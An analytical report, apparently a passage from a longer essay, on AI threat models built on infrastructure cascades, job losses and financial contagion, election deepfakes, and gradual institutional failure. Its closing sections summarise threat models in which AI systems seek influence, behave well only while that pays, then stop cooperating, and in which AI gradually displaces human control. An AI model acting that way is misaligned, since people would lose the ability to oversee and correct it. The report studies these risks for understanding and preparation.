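These recoveries depended on the type of damage. CrowdStrike's update left data intact on the 8.5 million machines it disabled, while NotPetya destroyed data but reached far fewer machines. No incident has yet destroyed data on as many machines as the CrowdStrike update disabled. Maersk needed ten days and outside help to rebuild 49,000 machines after NotPetya. Rebuilding 8.5 million would be about 170 jobs of that size, and the victims would be competing for the same technicians. Physical damage would take even longer to repair,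 because a large new transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

None of the cases comes close to collapse. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the November outages triggered panic buying, but a much larger rush in Britain in 2020 faded within weeks. Hackers have also spoiled food across Europe by attacking supermarket refrigerators, causing millions of dollars in losses, a tiny fraction of what European shops sell in a day. A strong reason for caution about this record is that states able to cause a much longer blackout may have held back for fear of retaliation, so the absence of a catastrophe may reflect their restraint as well as society's resilience.

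### Two readings of the outages

In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes the outages as a sign of growing fragility. He blames inexperienced people who use AI to write software they don't understand, AI agents with unrestricted access to the internet, and criminals and states that exploit AI. He thinks attackers may have the advantage for now. VandeHei and Allen call the outages "the first true wave of unintended consequences" of increasingly powerful AI and expect months of disruption as AI exposes weaknesses in decades-old systems.

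Both pieces claim more about what had already happened than the evidence supports. Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause its outage, and the FAA was investigating a router. Marcus also judged that his earlier prediction of the largest cyberattack in history was now "largely correct", citing an attack that week on Optimizely, whose software runs on other firms' websites. But Optimizely said that the attack affected fewer than 5 per cent of its customers and that the company removed the malicious code the same day. The NotPetya attack was far more destructive. The warnings about the future are harder to dismiss, because the number of newly found flaws is indeed large.

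Goldstein's explanation, that AI is adding strain to systems that were already weak, fits the known causes better. On this account, companies spent years adding features and putting off maintenance, and then pushed their staff to adopt AI quickly.

Lee stresses that "defense is doable" and that defenders know how to protect industrial systems. According to figures from his company, Dragos, industrial firms that could monitor all their equipment contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and firms that buy it may also be better run in other ways, so the monitoring probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The figures do show that recovery times vary widely between firms facing similar attacks.

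### The adaptation buffer

Whether defenders keep up depends partly on how much notice they get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this notice an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its spread to models that almost anyone can use. The buffer exists because the first model with a given ability is very expensive, but matching it soon becomes cheap. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She concludes that governments can't indefinitely prevent such abilities from spreading and should use the delay to prepare.

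Governments and companies can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the wide release of a capability or by predicting the capability before it arrives. If a capability takes 18 months to spread and forecasters predict it six months before it arrives, defenders have 24 months. A water company that needs 36 months to replace its control equipment would still be exposed for the last 12.

People can also waste the time they have to prepare. NotPetya struck in June, more than three months after Microsoft had fixed the main flaw the malware exploited. Another worldwide attack had used the same flaw in May, yet many networks still had unpatched machines. NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to reach patched machines, so even diligent firms were at risk.

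*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation should complement limits on what AI systems can do. Its companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, separates three kinds of adaptation: preventing harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying its later effects. For infrastructure, a patch is a defence that reduces direct damage, while spare transformers and practice at working without computers are remedies that reduce propagation. Unlike patches, remedies also work against attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws.

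The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar case for spreading defences across society. It calls attempts to stop AI from spreading brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. The argument is persuasive for hacking, where thousands of organisations can each improve their own security, but less so if many of them share a weakness that none can fix alone.

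Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, that several threats could arrive together, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also does not apply her idea to the danger that AI systems themselves take control, because people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than they are.

### What AI could change

Utilities began to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that the same pattern is repeating with AI, at higher stakes. AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, and it also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications to run.

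Most recorded failures between infrastructures have spread in one direction. But if the grid and AI couldn't run without each other, they would be closer to the paired networks in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, which collapse suddenly. How close depends on whether operators can run the grid without AI. If they can, losing a data centre is an inconvenience, but otherwise they may have no way to restart either system.

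An AI system might also adapt its attack to the defence, searching for new flaws as staff closed the old ones. The attackers behind NotPetya did not redesign it as firms recovered. Suppose firms hold seven days of stock and take five days to repair a failed system. In the earlier equation with repairs, failures then die out. If the attacker breaks half of all repaired systems again, each needs two repairs on average, and the effective repair time rises to ten days. About 30 per cent of the network then stays down for as long as the attack continues. Defenders can also use AI to speed up repairs, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

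Shared models are another new source of common-mode failure. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious control failure in a given year. If their systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they all rely on one AI model, and a flaw in that model would cause the failure, the chance is 1 per cent. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no neighbouring utility can help. The shared weakness can also be financial. Lee asks what would happen to operators if a market crash put their AI supplier out of business overnight.

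AI could also make failures spread faster. The Iberian grid went down in 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update, which was too slow to contain the damage. If AI systems in different companies react to each other within seconds, people will have no time to intervene. But automatic controls can also isolate a fault faster than any person could, as the devices on the French border did. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody has designed a safe way for the system to disconnect.

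The loss of people who can work manually may be the most serious change, because nearly every recovery described here relied on them. Maersk's clerks, Ukraine's electricity crews and doctors with paper charts could all do their jobs without computers. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. Such workers are like the spare specialists in Korowicz's factory example, who made a stoppage much less likely. A company can lose them over several years of retirements and redundancies without any sign of trouble until the system fails.

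## AI threat models that rely on job losses and financial contagion

AI could also start a cascade by working as intended. If it can do many people's jobs well and cheaply, employers may replace those people quickly. Those workers then spend less, firms with falling sales cut more jobs, borrowers default, and governments act too late to stop the downturn.

### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak. Citrini Research called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and was certain that parts of it would not happen.

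| Premise | In the scenario | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers quickly | Software firms cut staff, then other white-collar employers follow | From early 2026 |
| Their spending falls | Professionals take lower-paid work, and those still employed save more | Early 2027 |
| Firms cut further | Firms with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their profits | During 2027 |
| Loans fail | Software companies default, then insurers and mortgages come under strain | Late 2027 to 2028 |
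| Governments respond too late | Politicians argue over how to support displaced workers | Mid-2028 |

In one of Citrini's examples, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. A normal recession weakens its own cause. For example, builders who have put up too many houses stop building until the surplus is gone. Citrini describes its scenario as "a feedback loop with no natural brake" because falling sales give the company more reason to replace staff with AI.

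The scenario assumes that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. It then assumes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. But if 2 per cent of white-collar workers, with average spending for that group, stopped buying anything beyond necessities, discretionary spending would fall by only about 1.5 per cent. For a larger fall, the best-paid workers would have to lose their jobs first, or people who still have jobs would have to cut their spending out of fear, and the scenario includes both.

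The losses reach the financial system through private credit, in which investment funds rather than banks lend to companies. Many of these loans went to software companies whose customers can now build their own tools with AI. The funds lock up investors' money for years, so they can't suffer a run like those of 2007 to 2009. But the fund managers also own life insurers, which have invested policyholders' savings in the same loans. When the loans default, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

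Many readers treated the scenario as news. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the market's fall that week may have been the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction".

### When the loop fades and when it grows

In Citrini's example, the staff lose $30 million in wages. Half of that money goes to AI suppliers, and the company can keep the other half as profit or use it to lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain this money spend less of it than the staff would have.

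Suppose that workers who lose a dollar of income cut their spending by 80 cents, and that government benefits, paid for by borrowing, replace a share *t* of their lost wages. Suppose also that customers, shareholders and AI suppliers together spend or invest a share *g* of each dollar saved, including on new businesses. The first net fall in spending, for each dollar of lost wages, is

*d* = 0.8(1 − *t*) − *g*

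This fall reduces other people's incomes, and they cut back too. Suppose each dollar of lost spending leads to another 40 cents of cuts in this way, with taxes, savings and imports absorbing the rest. Citrini adds a further effect, in which firms respond to each dollar of lost sales by automating another *x* dollars of wages. Each dollar of lost spending then causes *R* = 0.4 + *xd* dollars more, and the total fall is *d*/(1 − *R*), as in the branching model of failures. With *x* set at 1, the results are:

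| Share of saved wages spent or invested (*g*) | Share of lost wages replaced by benefits (*t*) | First net fall per dollar (*d*) | *R* | Total fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | None: spending rises | – | None |
| 50% | 30% | $0.06 | 0.46 | $0.11 |
| 30% | 30% | $0.26 | 0.66 | $0.76 |
| 30% | 0% | $0.50 | 0.90 | $5.00 |
| 10% | 0% | $0.70 | 1.10 | No limit |

These values are illustrative, but modest public support can greatly reduce the total fall when *R* is close to 1. If *g* is 30 per cent, replacing 30 per cent of lost wages reduces it from $5.00 to $0.76.

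The loop grows without limit only if firms automate more because their sales are falling. If they don't, *x* is zero, *R* is 0.4 in every row, and even the worst case ends with a total fall of about $1.17. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States have disappeared mainly during recessions, which is some evidence that *x* is above zero. But *x* can't stay high indefinitely, because firms run out of jobs that the AI of the time can do.

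### What economists and investors replied

Most of the replies amount to claims that *g* is high or that *t* would rise. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman argued that large productivity gains would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. He allowed one exception, in which the people and firms that lose from AI are so indebted that they cut spending by much more than the winners increase theirs, but he saw no evidence of this.

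The borrowers in Citrini's account of the $13 trillion mortgage market are unlikely to spread financial contagion, because they have excellent credit records and paid a fifth of the price up front. Someone who bought a $500,000 house this way owes at most $400,000. In the scenario, prices fall by 11 per cent in San Francisco and by less in Seattle and Austin. After an 11 per cent fall, the house is worth $445,000, so an owner who loses a job can usually sell it and repay the loan. Many forced sales at once could push prices down much further, but in the scenario this has not yet happened by June 2028.

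In *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026), Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics says a fall in demand is plausible if a few technology firms make very large profits and save them. He answers that governments could tax those profits and spend the money, and that the pandemic showed they could act on a large scale. Citrini had anticipated part of this answer. Pandemic support was temporary, whereas workers replaced by AI might need help for years. A government that relies on taxing wages would also collect less just as it needed to spend more. Shearing's tax on profits would solve the revenue problem if politicians agreed to it in time.

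Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by the strategist Frank Flight, points out that owners of capital still spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers do. Flight also disputes Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, arguing that if measured output rises, someone must be buying it. This is correct, and it means output can't boom while total demand collapses. But the recession in Citrini's scenario remains possible, because output falls there in the first half of 2027.

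Citrini's own figures also make a very low *g* hard to believe, since technology companies keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres throughout the crisis. But much of this money buys imported equipment, so Taiwan and South Korea could gain the demand that the United States loses, as they do in the scenario.

Flight thinks the cost of computing would restrain automation. If firms automate quickly, they bid up the price of computing until people can do some tasks more cheaply. Flight (2026) adds in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computing a task requires rises with the square of its complexity, so a task three times as complex needs nine times as much. Better chips and software lower these costs, so the costs probably delay the replacement of workers more than they limit how many are eventually replaced.

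He concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing. These conditions are too strict, because spending in the table falls by five dollars for each dollar of lost wages even without near-total replacement, and a severe recession doesn't require a feedback loop that grows for ever.

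The economist Noah Smith complains in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that Citrini used no explicit model, so readers can't tell why the economy in its scenario crashes. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. A story's coherence therefore does little to show which outcome is more likely without estimates of quantities such as *g*, *t* and *x*.

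Even if everything in Citrini's memo came true, the result by June 2028 would be a recession with about as much unemployment as in 2009. The memo states that "repricing is not the same as collapse". A threat model that ends in collapse needs further steps, most of them political.

### When people are the input that firms replace

Easy substitution protected Germany in 2022 because firms and households could do without Russian gas, but it hurt Russia, which lost its largest customers. Workers competing with AI are sellers, as Russia was. The easier they are to replace, the better output holds up and the less they can charge for their work.

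The CES formula used for German gas can show this if AI takes the place of gas and labour takes the place of everything else. Suppose AI initially earns a tenth of all income, and its supply then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Labour's share of income | Rise in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 99% | 21% |
| 1 | 26% | 90% | 26% |
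| 2 | 48% | 74% | 22% |
| 5 | 70% | 59% | 11% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 90% | 47% | 0% |

Output grows most when AI replaces labour perfectly, but workers as a group then gain nothing. Total pay never falls in this formula, but the formula treats all workers as identical. If AI can do an accountant's work for $20,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay an accountant $80,000 for it. The accountant has to accept much less or find something that AI can't do. Citrini describes a product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. People like her also compete with existing drivers and push down their pay.

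The German case is therefore weak evidence against Citrini's scenario, in which firms always have the inputs they need but too few people can afford what they make. Adaptation can even spread the harm. A firm that replaces staff with AI protects its own profits, but the workers it replaces have less to spend at other firms.

### The evidence to late 2026

The American labour market was weak in November 2026, but it did not look like the start of mass replacement of workers by AI. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, from about 4.3 per cent when Citrini published its scenario. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000, which helps explain why unemployment fell despite the job losses. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, enough to keep unemployment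 steady when net immigration is close to zero.

The largest losses were in transport and warehousing, government, and retail, while financial firms cut 5,000 jobs. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The November figures may also change. Revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October counts, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

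Pay data give the scenario slightly more support. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 per cent over the year, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, so real pay grew by less than 1 per cent, if at all. But the year's oil shock raised prices, so AI need not be the reason real pay grew so little.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They did most of their analysis by June 2026 and found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

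National averages can hide losses in small groups. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to those in less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. The study controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may still have hurt beginners more than experienced workers. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 1 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would remove about one job in 800, too few to stand out in the national figures.

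Other evidence suggests less disruption. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. In February 2026, Citadel Securities reported that American job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on a year earlier, though that figure doesn't separate out entry-level jobs. The Danish and Stanford studies predate the AI systems of 2026, which can do much longer tasks on their own.

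The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that people had been paid for, such as design work and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. This doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs, because a freelance project comes with clear instructions and a definite end, while most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing and dealing with colleagues. But AI systems have improved so quickly that employment data from early 2026 are a poor guide to employment in 2028.

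Citrini's timetable has not been tested yet either. In the scenario, unemployment rises little in 2026 and the recession begins in 2027, so a rate of 4.0 per cent in November 2026 fits both the scenario and the replies to it.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The earliest date, May 2026, has passed without anything like this, but the forecast runs until May 2030. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026. Reaching 10 per cent would take about 10 million more, or roughly 250,000 a month until May 2030. American employers were cutting jobs at nearly three times that rate at the end of 2008, but unemployment would have to keep rising for three and a half years to reach Amodei's lower figure.

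### If the AI boom ends

Jobs could also disappear if AI disappoints investors. Krugman notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. The IMF says the current boom has supported growth in rich countries during the oil shock.

The AI boom supports the US economy less than the sums involved suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom. Building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the investment goes on imports. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In the model, if construction stopped and the share gains vanished, these effects would roughly reverse, but faster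 than they built up, and unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 4.3 per cent.

That would be a mild downturn, but the estimate is least reliable for the most dangerous outcome, a financial crisis. The Fed's models badly underestimated the effects of the one in 2008. Shareholders can absorb a large fall in share prices, as they did after 2000. Losses on loans are more dangerous, and AI companies are borrowing more.

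Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than their operations bring in. To pay for the rest, the companies increasingly rent data centres from owners who borrow from banks, private credit funds and investors who buy packages of loans. These arrangements can hide how much a technology company has promised to pay if a project fails. Many data centres also depend on a single tenant.

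AI computing equipment is poor collateral. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, including about $27 billion for computing equipment. Suppose lenders put up 70 per cent of the total, about $29 billion. If better chips halve the value of the equipment, the campus is worth about $27 billion, less than the debt. The lenders lose nothing while the tenant keeps paying rent, but if the tenant leaves, they can't recover all their money by selling the campus.

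These losses would spread furthest if the lenders relied on short-term borrowing, as banks did in 2007, because a run could then force them to sell assets. Private credit funds whose investors' money is locked up are safer in this respect, though the banks and insurers that lend to or invest in them may not be.

An investment bust and Citrini's crisis would usually hurt different borrowers. If AI disappoints, data centres stand empty but software companies keep their customers. If it succeeds, the reverse happens. A fund that has lent to both is partly protected, unless AI improves so quickly that it ruins software companies and makes existing data centres obsolete before they have paid for themselves.

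## AI threat models that rely on institutional failure

A recession like the one in Citrini's scenario becomes a collapse only if governments, courts and other public institutions also fail. Some AI threat models start with that institutional failure. In the fast version, AI-made falsehoods overwhelm an election and voters stop accepting the result. In the slow version, institutions keep running but gradually stop serving people because they no longer depend on people's work.

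### The elections of 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that American intelligence officials expected a flood of political deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, recordings or pictures of people doing or saying things they never did.

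The forecast was that AI would make fakes cheap to produce, more fakes would circulate, many voters would see and believe them, and enough voters would change their votes or lose trust in the result. Fakes did become cheap, but there is little sign that the later steps happened.

Before the British general election in July 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they confirmed 16 viral cases during the British campaign, and Europarabct gives 11 for the European Parliament and French elections combined. The American campaign had far more, but the researchers called even that volume "relatively moderate", according to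 Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to read out typed messages. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, and none exceeded a few hundred dollars. At $500 each, all 39 would have cost less than $20,000, so production costs can't have held propagandists back.

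Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of disinformation is reaching and convincing people. Falsehoods appeal mostly to people who already agree with them, so extra fakes compete for the same partisans. The Turing Institute's researchers also found that people who consumed deepfakes often already held the political views the deepfakes promoted. Simple edits made without AI worked just as well for that audience, and one American count found seven times as many of them as AI fakes.

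Warnings may also have helped keep the forecast from coming true. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* argues that the warnings made voters sceptical and put journalists and officials on alert. The best-known American fake was a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1. Regulators fined the consultant who ordered it $6 million, which may have discouraged imitators.

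Brookings thinks it is too early to conclude that AI had no effect on elections, because researchers have too little data. A count of viral fakes misses those shared in private messages, and it can't show what people came to believe. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that there was a deluge of AI fakes, but not to show that AI changed no votes.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Romania came closest to an institutional failure. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The reports mainly described networks of accounts and paid promotion, which don't require AI. Romania held the election again in May 2025 and the result stood. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine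 Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63 per cent of the vote.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test because campaigns paid to put AI-made material in front of voters, so reaching people was no longer the obstacle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found 33 such advertisements by May, with about $20 million behind them, and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million. More than two-thirds did not disclose the use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

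AI-generated political advertisements had no obvious effect on the midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. PolitiFact described one fake in which he called Jesus "a radical feminist". Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the AI advertisements, and Republicans lost heavily. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and its candidates might have done worse without the advertisements. A proper test would compare similar races with and without them.

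The outcome is even weaker evidence about trust. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, had reported experts' fears that voters would begin to doubt real footage, and experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) said that lost trust and deeper divisions might be the real harm. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which monitored online communities, found that the election results raised tensions but did not lead to disruption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerated talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

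Some evidence points the other way. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and offer almost 100 fabricated stories to news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected this operation, but counts of such operations leave out any that nobody detects.

Conversations with chatbots may also persuade people better than fakes do. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had American voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

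So far, few voters have had such conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. If all of them had moved 4 points in the same direction, the average shift among all adults would have been about 0.3 points. Most people ask for facts, and chatbots correctly answered 92 to 95 per cent of questions about how to vote, though fewer in Spanish. But in another survey, reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), about 40 per cent of voters had received election details through an AI search summary. If such summaries became as persuasive as the chatbots in the experiments, the record of 2024 would be a poor guide to future elections.

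### Three accounts of slow failure

In the slow accounts, institutions can fail even if voters believe nothing false. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, set out an early one in *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumes that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. In his scenario, companies and governments that use it get better at producing good figures, but the figures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. People notice and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand, so they need AI to make the corrections as well. States that slow down fall behind, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

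Figures can misrepresent reality even when no AI is involved. In 2014 inspectors found that police in England and Wales, who had been under pressure to cut crime figures, failed to record about a fifth of the crimes people reported to them. Auditors and an independent survey of victims helped expose the problem, and Christiano's account requires such checks to stop working.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a faster failure. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and they would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. Then a war, disaster or cyberattack leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate, their failures make the shock worse, and other systems fail in conditions they were never trained for. Christiano doesn't know how often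 training would produce such systems. He also points out that if people handle every small failure well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them, so a good record of adaptation could be misleading.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In her 2025 account, as summarised by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI causes many moderate harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms make one another worse and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a chain of events brings irreversible collapse. In the branching model, this is a slow rise in *R*. If *R* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the same initial failure does ten times as much total damage. Of the three accounts, hers depends most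 on propagation, so the record of past cascades is most relevant to it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither a final shock nor AI systems that seek power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep it so partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without their work and thought.
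3. If AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Failure in one system spreads to others, as when rich companies use their money to shape laws.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to feed themselves.

Falling wages are only an early part of this process. People could live comfortably for a long time on investments or public payments while companies and machines make more and more of the decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the argument into a flowchart and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, from how society uses AI and meets people's needs.

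### When sensible adaptations add up to harm

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each firm that replaces people with AI makes everyone slightly less safe, whereas each firm that found a substitute for gas in the German gas crisis made its customers safer. A bank that lets AI approve loans saves money and may make fewer mistakes. An army that lets AI plan its supply lines is harder to defeat. Neither intends to remove people from control, and a bank or army that refused to use AI would lose business or wars to those that did. Even the expectation of AI can reduce human control, since students and employers have less reason to invest in skills that a machine may soon have.

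How quickly AI-run firms displace firms that keep human review depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose AI-run firms start with a tenth of a market and grow by 10 per cent a year, while firms that keep human review grow by 5 per cent. The AI-run firms need about 47 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 25 per cent a year instead, they need about 13. The change would be faster if other firms copied them. A national law requiring human review at every firm would remove the advantage at home, but foreign rivals could still have it.

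Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Oil states are the nearest precedent, and the evidence from them is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But even Norway needs its citizens as teachers, police and soldiers, so no oil state shows what would happen if a government needed almost none of its citizens.

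The 2026 midterms tested the fifth premise on a small scale. By mid-July, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, had put $43.3 million into congressional races (WYSU, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Their spending did not reliably win elections, but it was a bad year for Republicans in general, and money may influence legislation more through lobbying than through elections.

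### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor give the broadest reply in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, using it in products, and changing organisations to benefit from it. They expect the organisational changes to take decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

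Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the claim that competition favours giving up control of AI. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and give self-driving cars as an example. Cruise lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later closed the service, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. The argument is convincing where mistakes are as visible as a crash, but less so for a lending system that slowly gets worse at serving customers while profits rise.

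Federal Reserve economists found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, which supports the forecast of slow spread. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly. The main disagreement is over whether institutions that keep people in charge can remain competitive once AI does most work better than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, and expect many people's jobs to become supervising AI. They do expect serious harm to institutions along the way, including inequality and damage to democracy. They compare it to the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution, which labour movements and reforms eventually eased.

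Jedlička, a Czech philosopher, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", whereas people have usually fought over technologies that threatened them. The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the resistance. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks most would be badly directed. Jedlička also warns that some of the worst disruption could come before advanced AI arrives, from how people react to expecting it.

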